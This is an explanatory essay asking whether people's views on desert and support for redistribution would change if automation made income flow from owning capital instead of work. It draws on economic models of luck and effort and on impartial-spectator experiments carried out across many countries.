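# Do beliefs about desert and redistribution change when income stops tracking contribution?

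## What it means for income to track contribution

Desert is the idea that a person ought to receive something because of what they did or are. People often defend unequal incomes on this ground. Many find it fair, for example, that a surgeon earns more than a hospital porter, because they think the surgeon does more or harder work. Those who think luck decides who is rich tend to favour redistribution, meaning taxes and transfers that narrow the income gap. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on what people find fair, cites the economist Thomas Piketty for the view that modern societies often justify inequality by differences in merit.

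The defence suits an economy in which most income is pay for work. In developed countries, workers have historically received 60 to 80% of national income. The rest, the capital share, has gone to owners of assets such as buildings, machines and company shares. Automation could reverse those proportions, making people's incomes depend mainly on what they own. How people would judge the resulting inequality depends partly on what they now mean by calling income "earned".

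### Effort, output and market value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a desert claim as having a deserver, a thing deserved and a desert base, which is the feature of the deserver that supports the claim. For example, a student deserves a high grade because her work was excellent. Most disputes are about the base. Suppose an employee works hard, produces a lot, has stayed loyal to the firm and needs money because of illness in the family. Her colleagues may agree that she deserves a raise but disagree about why.

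The usual basis for deserving income is contribution, meaning what a person adds to output, but the word is ambiguous. Philosophers commonly distinguish desert based on effort from desert based on performance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Economists often use "contribution" to mean the market price of a person's labour or property.

Whether a surgeon, a founder and an heir who each receive $300,000 a year contribute equally depends on how contribution is measured. The surgeon earns a salary. The founder receives dividends from a medical-equipment company that she started fifteen years ago and no longer runs, and the heir receives dividends from shares in the same company that his mother left him. Measured by market value, their contributions are equal, because the surgeon's labour and the two blocks of shares each bring in $300,000. Measured by output, their contributions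 differ. The surgeon treats patients this year. The founder made a large contribution in the past, along with her employees and investors, and nobody can say exactly how much of the company would exist without her. The heir has contributed nothing himself, although his capital has contributed. Measured by effort, the surgeon, who works sixty hours a week, contributes much more than the founder does now, and the heir contributes nothing.

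The measures can also diverge for a single person. If an ageing population wants more hip replacements, a surgeon's pay may rise by half while she works the same hours and performs the same number of operations. The raise is market luck, a gain people get because demand happens to favour a skill or asset they have.

Writers have long disagreed about which measure of contribution should count. Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, imagines a perfectly equal society in which an entrepreneur like Steve Jobs introduces a product that benefits everyone and makes the entrepreneur much richer than the rest. Mankiw defends such high incomes as just deserts for a larger contribution. A critic in *Just Deserts?* disputes the economic theory that pay measures contribution and stresses bargaining power instead. According to the Mises Institute's *Economic Indulgences*, the twentieth-century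 economist Frank Knight raised a related objection to the claim that markets give each producer the wealth he creates. Knight argued that a person's output owes much to luck and to biological and social inheritance, for which the person is not responsible. In a passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 87*, even Friedrich Hayek, a famous defender of markets, says people are too ready to see personal merit where there is only high market value.

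Mankiw's story fits the founder but not the heir, whose claim is an entitlement, meaning that it rests on the rules of an institution. If a grandfather leaves everything to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and kind one, the law entitles the vicious grandchild to the money, but most people would deny that he deserves it. Automation could weaken many desert claims without changing any legal title to property.

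### Luck and the three fairness views

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person chose to take, such as buying a lottery ticket. Brute luck is chance that a person neither chose nor could avoid, such as suddenly going blind from a genetic condition, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*. *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2024) treats Dworkin's 1981 articles as the first account of the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own.

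The boundary is blurry. If the person who went blind had turned down affordable insurance, their later poverty would be partly the result of a gamble. A farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flood does, in a sense, choose a risk, but she has little opportunity to avoid one.

By these definitions, the heir's fortune is brute luck. The founder's is largely option luck, since she could have kept a salaried job, though she did not choose the talent that made the gamble worth taking. Fortunes from AI would be similarly mixed. Someone who bought shares in an AI company before a boom took a risk and won, but people with no savings could not have taken that risk.

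Researchers distinguish three views about when such gaps are fair. Egalitarians consider an equal division fair, whatever caused the inequality. Meritocrats consider inequality fair when it reflects performance or effort and unfair when it reflects luck. Libertarians consider the original division fair whatever caused it, including luck, though Almås and colleagues add the condition that the procedure was fair.

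*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2005) models a person's income as the amount she invests multiplied by a rate of return. She chooses the investment, which stands for effort, while the return, which stands for talent, is assigned at random. If Anna invests 200 kroner and quadruples it, and Berit invests 100 and doubles it, Anna makes 800 and Berit makes 200, for a total of 1,000. An egalitarian would give each of them 500. A libertarian would let each keep what she made. Someone who holds people responsible only for effort would divide the total in proportion to the investments, giving Anna 667 and Berit 333.

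Cappelen and colleagues call this last rule liberal egalitarianism. It is a version of the meritocratic view in which people deserve income for their effort. If Anna's higher return had come from her own skill instead of a random draw, a meritocrat who rewards output would have let her keep the 800 kroner, while one who rewards effort would have given her 133 kroner less. So two people can both say that income should follow merit and still disagree about her share.

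Of the three, only the meritocrat judges an income gap by where the money came from. If ownership replaced work as the source of a gap, a consistent egalitarian would still object to it and a consistent libertarian would still accept it. Any change in what a society finds fair would therefore have to come from its meritocrats or from people who switch views.

### How full automation could break the link

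In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. They use "full automation" to mean a state in which capital is abundant and machines can feasibly produce every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would be possible without them.

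They argue that capital and labour have so far been complements. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. When the rich save and buy more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise, so accumulating capital has tended to correct the inequality it causes. Robots that can do any job would turn capital into a substitute for labour. They would stay useful as they multiplied because they wouldn't need workers to operate them, and the share of income that goes to their owners would rise towards 100%.

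Economists often assume that the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^θ, where K/L is capital per worker and θ is higher the more easily one can replace the other. Suppose capital's share of income starts at one third, so that owners receive 1 dollar for every 2 that workers receive, and capital per worker then quadruples. If θ = −1, the ratio falls to 1:8 and the capital share to 11%. If θ = 0.5, the ratio rises to 1:1 and the capital share to 50%, and further accumulation raises it more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as strong evidence that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States, which implies that θ has been negative there. They expect AI to make θ positive.

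Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach nearly the same conclusion in a different way. In their model, AI replaces human thinking but still needs physical equipment, mainly computing hardware and robots, and the share of income going to that equipment rises towards 1.

It is unclear whether the shift has begun. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reproduced in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labour share falls from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. But in a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas said the accounting had changed over those decades, and he cited work in which the fall disappears once the accounting is held constant.

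Economists also disagree about how far capital's share of income would rise. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds a rising share plausible and a share of 100% much less so. Labour income vanishes only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital keeps earning more than savers require no matter how much of it exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's machines obsolete and investors must recover that loss. Capital's share might settle at 60 or 70%. In the same interview with Patel, Trammell called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share ambiguous, because people might quickly have enough of everything machines make and spend their money on services they want from a human being. He still thinks it likelier that new automated goods will keep absorbing most spending. The difference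 between 70% and 100% probably matters less for beliefs about desert than for economic theory. At 70%, most income already comes from ownership, though enough people would still live on wages for talk of hard work to stay familiar.

Growiec and colleagues observe that each person has only one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. On the Gini index, where 0 is equality and 1 means that one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. They conclude that with full automation, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save the most and take well-judged investment risks. Entrepreneurial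 talent would stop producing new fortunes once machines were the entrepreneurs. They describe income in such a world as "almost completely divorced from any notion of 'merit'".

Income would stop tracking effort and personal output, with saving as a partial exception, but it would still track market value. Growiec and colleagues assume that payments to capital and labour still roughly follow what each adds to the value of production, so the owner of a thousand robots would receive about what the robots produce. Anyone who already thinks that dividends are earned could still think so. The change would also be gradual, because some of the richest people at the transition would be founders who, like Mankiw's entrepreneur, could claim to have earned their wealth, while their grandchildren would have a weaker claim.

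### Two predictions

Trammell and Patel write that the shift to capital should make redistribution easier "as long as democracy lasts". Their main reason is that a society that no longer depends on hard work and entrepreneurship need not encourage them by letting people keep a large share of what they earn. Their other reason, which concerns desert, is that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality from labour. They credit this claim to Piketty and offer no data for it.

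The argument depends on full or nearly full automation. It also depends on democracy surviving the change, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge the worry that a ruling elite with a robotic army could do without popular support. Governments would have to cooperate, because owners can move capital abroad far more easily than workers can move themselves. The argument also has to outweigh the harm that capital taxes would do to growth. Finally, voters would have to judge capital income as the essay supposes, in a future where they may have few wage earners to compare the owners with.

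Present-day evidence can address the question about voters, which yields two predictions. The first, falling acceptance, is that people tolerate less inequality as income loses its link to contribution. The second, replacement, is that people stop claiming the rich earned their money and defend the same gap on other grounds, such as property rights or the general benefit of investment. Both could be true, since acceptance might fall among some people while others find a new defence, or fall for a time and then recover. The two would lead to very different politics. Elites matter particularly for replacement because they have the most to gain from a new justification and the best means of spreading it.

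An example helps tell the two apart. A voter opposes a tax on large fortunes today because she thinks the rich worked for them. Ten years later she sees that most fortunes come from owning machines, so her belief about causes has changed. If she is still a meritocrat, she now finds the gap unfair, as falling acceptance predicts. But her fairness principle may also change, so that she thinks whatever people lawfully own is fairly theirs, which is replacement. Or she may keep her principle and judge the fortunes undeserved, but still oppose the tax because she distrusts the government or expects the money to leave the country.

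Conversely, she might come to support the tax without changing her view of what the rich deserve. Her only reason might be that the tax no longer discourages anyone from working, which is Trammell and Patel's main reason for it.

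## Economic models linking beliefs about luck to redistribution

Since the 1990s, economists have built models in which voters' beliefs about luck and effort affect how much a country redistributes. These models differ from a 1981 benchmark model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, in which voters care only about their own income.

### The self-interest benchmark

In the benchmark model, the government taxes all income at one rate and gives everyone an equal share of the revenue. If the mean income is $50,000 and the tax is 10%, a voter who earns $40,000 pays $4,000 and gets back $5,000. Anyone who earns less than the mean gains from a higher tax, up to the point where it discourages too much work. A few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, so the median voter, who has as many people earning more than her as less, wants some redistribution. Her preferred rate wins because her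 vote decides the majority.

Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution*, give a formula for the tax rate the median voter chooses. In the simplest case, people choose all their effort after they learn the tax rate. The median voter then picks a rate of 17% if the mean income is 25% above hers, and 25% if it is 50% above. She never picks a rate above 50%, however high the mean income is, because taxes discourage work. Her choice does not depend on whether the rich worked for their money.

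The benchmark implies that more unequal countries redistribute more. In an earlier article with the same title, Alesina and Angeletos (2005) point out that the United States and continental Western Europe show the opposite. The Gini index of pre-tax income (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 38.5 in the United States and 29.1 in Europe, yet government was about 30% of GDP in the United States and 45% in Europe.

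The benchmark also implies that a voter's family history should not matter once her own income is known. *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics* (Piketty, 1995) reproduces voting figures from years between 1949 and 1966, averaged over six Western countries. Among low-income voters, 72% of those with low-income parents voted for left-wing parties, against 49% of those with high-income parents. Among high-income voters, the figures were 38% and 24% respectively.

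### Learning from one's own family

In Piketty's explanation, voters all want to help children from poor families and know that taxes discourage effort. But they have learned different things about how much effort raises income, so they disagree about how much a tax would reduce total income.

In his model, each generation of a family earns either a high or a low income. The chance of a high income is a starting chance, which is higher for children of the rich, plus a gain from effort. A family sees how often it succeeds but cannot see the two parts separately.

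Suppose a poor child has a 20% chance of success without effort, each unit of effort adds 20 percentage points, and families work in proportion to how much they think each unit adds. A family that knows the truth puts in one unit and succeeds 40% of the time. A pessimistic family thinks a unit adds only 10 points, so it puts in half a unit and succeeds 30% of the time. It explains this record as a 25% chance without effort plus 5 points from effort. An optimistic family thinks a unit adds 30 points, so it puts in one and a half units and succeeds 50% of the time. It attributes 45 of those points to effort, which actually added 30.

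Both families are wrong, but each succeeds exactly as often as it expects to, so neither has a reason to change its mind. To learn the truth, some generation would have to stop working or "work like mad" just to see what happened, and no generation wants to make that sacrifice for its descendants.

The optimists want lower taxes and work harder, so more of them become rich. Left-wing families are therefore more common among the poor, and families that have moved up or down fall in between, as in the voting figures. Two countries with the same social mobility can also keep different taxes for a long time. Piketty suggests that nineteenth-century America differed from Europe and that the beliefs persisted after the difference had gone. When he lets families learn from the national income distribution and tax rate as well, the disagreement narrows but does not disappear.

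Desert plays only a small role in Piketty's model. He cites surveys in which rich and poor agree that people deserve unequal rewards only for things they control, such as effort. But the voters in his model oppose a high tax because it would reduce effort, and they would still oppose it for that reason if they thought nobody deserved anything.

### Taxing luck that nobody can see

In Alesina and Angeletos's model, voters dislike any gap between what people have and what they deserve for their talent and effort. Income from any other source counts as luck, including gains from corruption. The government cannot see which part of a person's income is luck, so it has to tax the deserved and lucky parts at the same rate.

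A stripped-down version, which ignores incentives, shows what rate such a voter wants. Let a person's income be e + n, where e is what she deserves for her effort and n is luck. Luck is independent of effort and averages zero. The government taxes income at rate t and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue, which is t times the mean income m. After tax she has

(1 − t)(e + n) + tm.

Subtracting e gives the gap between what she has and what she deserves:

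(1 − t)n − t(e − m).

The term (1 − t)n is luck that the tax fails to remove. The term t(e − m) is what the tax wrongly takes from people who deserve more than the average, or wrongly gives to people who deserve less. Because luck and effort are independent, the average squared gap across the population is

(1 − t)²Var(n) + t²Var(e),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely something differs between people. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the rate that makes this as small as possible:

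t = Var(n) / (Var(e) + Var(n)).

The fair tax rate equals luck's share of the variance in income. If that share rises from 25% to 90%, so does the tax rate the voter wants.

Suppose two people each deserve $60,000 in a country where the mean income is $50,000, but good luck raises one's income to $80,000 and bad luck lowers the other's to $40,000. If tax revenue is shared equally among everyone, a 25% tax leaves them with $72,500 and $42,500. A 90% tax leaves them with $53,000 and $49,000, which nearly closes the undeserved gap but puts both well below what they deserve. This voter would choose such a high tax only if luck caused most of the income differences in the country. If every gap doubled and luck's share stayed the same, this voter would choose the same tax, whereas Meltzer and Richard's median voter would raise it.

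The formula assumes that luck is added to the reward for effort. But in practice, luck often makes one person's effort pay more than another's. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) found that Americans redistribute less when luck works this way.

Incentives complicate the result because the tax affects how much of the variation in income comes from luck. A high tax makes people work and invest less, which reduces the income differences that come from effort. Luck varies as much as before, so its share of the variation rises and voters see more reason to tax.

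Alesina and Angeletos describe a simple case, which they credit to a referee, where people make all their investments before the vote and have to guess the tax. Suppose that without any tax, the variance due to luck would be 16% of the variance due to effort. If people expect a 50% tax, they invest half as much, and the variance due to effort falls to a quarter of its untaxed level. Luck then accounts for 39% of the total variance, so voters choose a 39% tax. If people then expect 39%, they invest more and voters choose 30%. The rate eventually settles at 20%, where luck accounts for 20% of the variance.

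If people start by expecting a 90% tax, they invest very little. Luck then accounts for 94% of inequality, voters choose a 94% tax, and the rate climbs to 100%. The same country therefore has two stable outcomes, which Alesina and Angeletos label "US" and "EU". Voters in both are right about how much luck and effort matter in their own country, because effort explains more of the inequality where taxes are low. The low-tax outcome disappears if luck's untaxed variance is more than a quarter of effort's. In the full model, people choose some of their effort after the vote, which keeps the high tax below 100%.

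Di Tella and Dubra (2013) criticized Alesina and Angeletos's model in a comment also titled *Fairness and Redistribution*. They built an example with several possible tax rates even though luck plays no part in it, and they showed that the person the model treats as the median voter generally isn't. Alesina and colleagues conceded the mistake about the median voter and recovered their results with a different voting model, in which two parties compete for voters who also have party loyalties. They replied that the example without luck depends on combining fairness with the benchmark's selfish motive. Without that motive, an economy with no luck has only one outcome, a tax of zero, so the connection between luck and the fair tax rate still holds.

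### Believing in effort because the belief is useful

Sixty percent of Americans but only 26% of Europeans said that the poor are lazy or lack willpower. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006), doubt that both groups are right. They cite evidence that children are about as likely to move up or down in the United States as in European welfare states, and that the poorest fifth work similar hours in both places.

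Their explanation is motivated belief, a belief that people hold partly because it is comforting or useful. Most people find it hard to work today for a reward that is years away. Someone who thinks effort is well rewarded will work harder, and this can leave her better off even if she is too optimistic, because she would otherwise have worked too little.

In the model, people receive discouraging news about how much effort pays. Each person can keep the news in mind or, with some difficulty, suppress it by avoiding reminders and looking for reassuring stories. Everyone then votes on a tax, and afterwards decides how hard to work. The mathematics is the same if parents receive the news and decide whether to hide it from their children.

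People may know that they tend to suppress bad news. Suppose bad news arrives half the time and people suppress it 60% of the time. Someone who remembers no bad news and correctly accounts for this tendency should be only 62.5% confident that none arrived. If she did receive bad news and suppressed it, she is still more optimistic than the news justified.

Taxes reduce both the effort that a belief inspires and the reward for that effort, so the belief's motivational benefit is proportional to (1 − t)². The benefit is four times as large at a 20% tax as at a 60% tax. If the burden of suppressing bad news is smaller than the benefit at low taxes but larger than the benefit at high taxes, people suppress the news where taxes are low and face it where taxes are high. Optimists then vote for low taxes and pessimists for high ones, both out of self-interest, which again produces two stable outcomes.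 The optimists want low taxes because they expect to move up and think taxes would discourage valuable work.

Bénabou and Tirole draw on long interviews with working-class Americans. Maria, a poor cleaner interviewed by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, wondered whether executives deserved $60,000 a year for sitting at a desk. She then talked herself out of the thought by supposing that they might have a lot of writing to do. The interview shows her protecting a belief, but it cannot show that she did so to keep herself working. Experiments with windfalls are a better test.

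People may also hold this belief because they find it comforting to think that the world is fair, or because they expect to be rewarded in an afterlife. Bénabou's later model in *Ideology* applies the same reasoning to beliefs about markets and governments, which people may distort to stay hopeful about their own or their children's prospects.

### If effort earned nothing

None of these economists modelled a society in which effort earns nothing, although Alesina and Angeletos came close when they considered an economy dominated by luck. Predictions for such a society are therefore inferences from the economists' equations.

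In the self-interest benchmark, a median voter with less than the mean income stops short of a 100% tax only because taxes discourage work. If work produced nothing, that voter would choose a tax of 100%. This argument matches Trammell and Patel's main reason for expecting redistribution to become easier, but it leaves out the drawbacks of taxing capital.

The simplified fairness formula also gives 100%, since Var(e) is zero. But this result depends on what voters count as effort. Alesina and Angeletos include accumulating physical capital among the activities that people deserve to profit from, so someone who saved and bought robots would deserve some of the return. In their version with inheritance, a bequest is fair to the extent that it came from the talent and effort of earlier generations. A founder's grandchildren would then deserve the part of their fortune that came from her work.

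How long that claim lasted would depend on how fortunes grow. In the model, a bequest earns no return and each generation passes on only a fraction of its wealth. If each passed on half, an eighth of what the founder deserved would be left after three generations. Fortunes invested in robots might grow instead, and the deserved part would then grow with the lucky part. Voters who accepted this account of inheritance could continue to see large fortunes as partly fair for a very long time. Alesina and Angeletos note, however, that society may not want to hold children responsible for their parents' laziness, and an earlier draft of their article entitled children to only a fraction of a fair bequest.

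In Piketty's model, beliefs can lag behind the facts. If effort truly had no return, his voters should want the highest possible tax, because it would help poor children and any drop in effort would not lower anyone's chance of success. But the pessimistic family, which puts in half a unit of effort and now succeeds 20% of the time, could explain its results as a 15% starting chance plus 5 points for effort. It could infer from the fall from 30% that something had changed, but not what. Piketty assumes that the true chances stay fixed and leaves changing ones to future research.

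Such a lag seems unlikely under full automation, because people would see that employers had stopped hiring and would not have to infer the change from their own incomes. It is more plausible if capital's share of income rises to 60 or 70% while many people still have jobs, some get promoted, and nobody can easily tell how much effort contributed to those promotions.

If income stopped tracking contribution, believing that effort is rewarded would harm people in Bénabou and Tirole's model, because it would make them work for nothing. Nobody would go to the trouble of suppressing evidence that effort goes unrewarded, and the poorer majority would vote for high taxes out of self-interest. People would still want comfort, though, and could find it by deciding that the rich deserve their wealth for some other reason, such as prudence or good judgement about investments.

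Bénabou and Tirole write that their model can also describe how receptive people are to competing political propaganda. On that reading, owners who kept preaching hard work would persuade fewer people once listeners had no use for the message. A hopeful message might do better, such as that anyone's children could own a profitable share of the machines. The model thus allows for replacement, in which people defend the same inequality on new grounds, but does not show that it would happen.

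### Voters with different principles

Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, object to the assumption that all voters apply the same principle of fairness and differ only in their beliefs about the world. They had 1,975 Americans divide money between two workers, once when a lottery had decided the workers' pay and once when performance had. They used these choices to identify egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats. About half the sample were meritocrats. Harrs and Sterba then compared the three groups' views on policies such as universal health care.

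Egalitarians supported redistribution 0.88 standard deviations more than libertarians did, while the gap between people in the lowest and highest income brackets was 0.46. Beliefs about luck and merit strongly predicted meritocrats' views and were less predictive for everyone else. Meritocrats who attributed inequality to luck supported redistribution as much as egalitarians did, and those who attributed it to merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. The same pattern appeared among 10,366 people in five European countries. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing meritocrats' beliefs would change their support for redistribution. They do fit the models' account of meritocrats, but they are evidence against applying that account to all voters.

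Harrs and Sterba write a voter's preferred tax rate as the rate she considers fair plus an adjustment for self-interest. The adjustment is positive if she earns less than the mean, and it shrinks as she cares more about fairness. An egalitarian's fair rate is 100%, a libertarian's is zero, and a meritocrat's is the share of income variance due to luck. If that share rose from 25% to 90%, the meritocrat's fair rate would rise with it and the other two would stay the same.

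The political effect would depend on who held the deciding vote. Among 100 voters, of whom 25 are libertarians, 50 are meritocrats and 25 are egalitarians, the average preferred tax would rise by only half as much as it would if everyone were a meritocrat. But the median voter is a meritocrat, so the rate that wins a majority would rise from 25% to 90%. If 51 of the 100 were libertarians, the winning rate would stay at zero.

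Redistribution would also stay low if enough meritocrats became libertarians as ownership replaced work. None of the models explains when people make this switch. Alesina and Angeletos leave open why societies consider some sources of income fair and others not, but they suggest that a preference for fairness may represent a social norm that helps produce a better outcome for everyone. A norm of letting people keep what they earn does this by encouraging them to work. Under full automation, the norm would no longer serve that purpose, and the theory does not predict which norm would replace it.

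## Experiments that compare luck with performance

It is hard to tell from votes and opinion polls whether people object to income gaps caused by luck in particular. An American who opposes a tax on the rich may think that income from luck is fair, that the rich worked for their money, or that the government would waste the revenue. Economists separate these reasons in experiments by creating a small income gap, telling participants exactly what caused it and letting them change it.

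### The impartial spectator

Around 1999, economists began to model people as simply disliking unequal outcomes. Almås and colleagues explain in their review that many of the experiments behind those models used "manna from heaven", money that nobody had earned. With no work to reward and no original division to respect, every fairness view implies an equal split, so these experiments could not distinguish between them.

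In 2000 the economist James Konow published an experiment in which students in Los Angeles did a task that produced earnings. Other participants, called impartial spectators, divided the earnings of two of the students and gained nothing from the choice. The spectators knew how much each student had produced, and they mostly divided the money in proportion to that. *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (Telle and Tjøtta, 2023) traces the idea of an impartial spectator to Adam Smith, who thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair outsider would see it.

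The investment experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, published in 2007, also used students but gave them a financial stake in the outcome. Each student proposed how to divide money between herself and several partners in turn, and for each pair, one of the two proposals was chosen at random with equal odds. The researchers therefore had to estimate how much of each choice came from selfishness and how much from a view of fairness. They found substantial numbers of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians. A spectator's choice is easier to interpret because she has no money of her own at stake.

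### The United States and Norway

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden extended the spectator design to the general population. They recruited 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 1,000 spectators each from the United States and Norway. The workers unscrambled sentences and recognised codes for a $2 fee and a possible bonus. For each task, the researchers paired the workers and provisionally assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. A spectator then decided how much each would receive.

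The researchers randomly assigned every spectator to one of three treatments:

- **Luck:** a lottery decided which worker got the $6.
- **Merit:** the more productive worker got the $6.
- **Costly redistribution:** a lottery decided, and each dollar given to the other worker took two dollars from the winner. An equal split left them with $2 each.

Accepted inequality is the income gap the spectator leaves between the two workers, divided by their total income. It is 1 if one worker gets all $6, 0.67 if the workers get $5 and $1, 0.33 if they get $4 and $2, and 0 if each gets $3.

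| Treatment | Accepted inequality, US | Accepted inequality, Norway | Equal splits, US | Equal splits, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.36 | 0.17 | 54% | 78% |
| Merit | 0.56 | 0.32 | 15% | 36% |
| Costly redistribution | 0.37 | 0.22 | 58% | 76% |

Americans accepted about a third less inequality when it came from luck than when it came from performance. Norwegians accepted about half as much inequality from luck as from performance. Americans still accepted slightly more inequality from a lottery than Norwegians did from performance. The difference between the countries was also larger than the difference between conservatives and others. Averaged over the three treatments, Norwegian conservatives accepted less inequality (0.32) than Americans who were not conservatives (0.40).

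Spectators barely reacted to the cost of redistribution, even though half of whatever they took from the winner was lost. The change was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either country. This is awkward for Trammell and Patel, who expect redistribution to become easier mainly for reasons to do with incentives. If voters resemble these spectators, their views would change less if the incentive argument against redistribution stopped applying than if the desert argument did. But the cost in the experiment was money lost in the transfer, and voters may care more about a tax that stops people from working or investing. Almås and colleagues also note that evidence from other experiments is mixed. Most of those experiments gave participants a stake in the outcome and had each make several choices.

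In *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, Barr and Miller (2019) report that merit raised accepted inequality by 0.25 among Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and by 0.12 among other Americans. The pattern did not appear in Norway. They call the finding potentially very important, but the difference between the two American groups is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

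### From choices to fairness views

Each spectator saw only one treatment, so the researchers could not tell which fairness view an individual held. They could still estimate how common each view was, because random assignment made the groups similar on average.

- The share of **egalitarians** is the share of spectators who split the money equally in the merit treatment.
- The share of **libertarians** is the share who left everything with the winner in the luck treatment.
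- The share of **meritocrats** is the share who gave more to the productive worker in the merit treatment, minus the share who gave more to the winner in the luck treatment.

The subtraction removes people who would favour the better-paid worker in either case. It requires assumptions about choices that nobody observed, for example that someone who lets a lottery winner keep everything would also let a more productive worker keep everything.

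Suppose a population is 30% egalitarian, 40% meritocratic and 30% libertarian, and meritocrats let a more productive worker keep the full amount. When performance decides all income, the meritocrats and libertarians leave a gap of 1 and the egalitarians leave none, so average accepted inequality is 0.70. When chance decides all income, only the libertarians leave the gap, and the average is 0.30. The fall of 0.40 equals the share of meritocrats because only they change their choice. If the population were 45% egalitarian, 10% meritocratic and 45% libertarian, accepted inequality would fall only from 0.55 to 0.45.

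In the real experiment, 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians were meritocrats, a difference that could be due to chance. But libertarians made up 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians, while egalitarians made up 15% and 36%. The remaining 18% of Americans and 8% of Norwegians correspond mostly to spectators who took some of a lottery winner's money but less than half.

In the United States, accepted inequality was 0.20 higher under merit than under luck. This gap is only about half the share of meritocrats, because many spectators who rewarded the more productive worker still gave something to the other. A meritocrat who divides the money $4 and $2 under merit and equally under luck accepts 0.33 less inequality under luck. The difference is 1 for the hypothetical meritocrats, who give the more productive worker everything under merit.

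### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World*, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* on 7 September 2026, reports a much larger version of the experiment. The spectators were more than 65,000 people in 60 countries that hold about 80% of the world's population. Gallup recruited them in 2018 as part of its World Poll, with at least 1,000 in each country and more than 3,600 in China. The three treatments were the same, with the $6 adjusted for local prices. Spectators could leave the money as it was, divide it $4.50 and $1.50, or divide it equally.

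In an early presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that people accepted more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck, a difference of 0.26. Introducing a cost of redistribution raised accepted inequality by 0.05. According to the team's 2022 review, the cost made a clear difference in about a third of the countries. The 2025 version of *Fairness Across the World* again found that the source of inequality matters substantially more than the cost of reducing it.

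Countries differed mainly in how much inequality people accepted when it came from luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery, followed by Canadians and the Dutch. The Chinese accepted the most, followed by the Vietnamese and Indians. The order was quite different when inequality came from performance. People in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi accepted the least, and people in Vietnam, Estonia, China and the United States accepted the most. Americans ranked near the middle of the world for luck and fourth from the top for performance.

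The effect of merit was largest in Canada and Australia and smallest in India and China. The libertarian view was most common in China and India. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published study, reports that most people there opposed redistributing money gained by chance. In an interview for Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, described meritocracy as a Western idea, not a global one.

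The share of meritocrats rises with national income (correlation 0.62). Almås and colleagues offer two explanations, which they cannot separate with their data. People living under institutions that reward performance may come to believe in them because they want to see their world as fair. Or people who already hold meritocratic views may vote for such institutions.

A third possibility is that people in different places understood the lottery differently. Tungodden points out that some cultures have no concept of luck and find a meaning in every event. A spectator who thinks the winner was meant to win might choose not to redistribute the money without being a libertarian. The researchers plan to study the role of religion.

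A follow-up experiment described in NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* found a similar contrast between the countries when the recipients were children rather than anonymous online workers. Two children completed the same task, only one received a reward, and an adult could redistribute it. In Norway 62% of adults split the reward equally, compared with 19% in Shanghai. Income, education and parenthood did not account for the difference.

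If these results carry over to real economies, people in Canada or Norway are much more likely than people in China or India to become less accepting of inequality as income loses its link to contribution. In China, most people would have little reason to change their minds, because they already accept a large gap that a lottery created.

### What people think causes inequality

In the same survey, respondents rated whether harder work was a main reason the rich are richer than the poor, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other versions of the question replaced harder work with luck, inborn ability, selfishness, willingness to take risks, patience, family opportunities or illegal activities.

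Hard work and ability ranked last among the eight causes. The average answer for each was slight disagreement, and the most common answer was "strongly disagree". For the other six causes, the most common answer was "strongly agree". Family opportunities ranked first both in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and elsewhere. Luck ranked higher in OECD countries, and crime ranked higher elsewhere.

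People's beliefs about the causes of inequality were unrelated to the choices they made as spectators. For example, women who let a lottery winner keep everything were no more likely than others to think that the rich in their country had worked for their money.

Almås and colleagues found that people wanted more redistribution if they accepted less inequality in the experiment, or if they attributed wealth to family background, luck, crime or selfishness. Those who attributed it to hard work wanted less. Across countries, support for redistribution had no clear relationship to how unequal incomes were, but it rose strongly with the belief that the country's inequality was unfair. The average respondent agreed that the government should reduce the gap between rich and poor (4.19 out of 5), with the United States the most striking exception.

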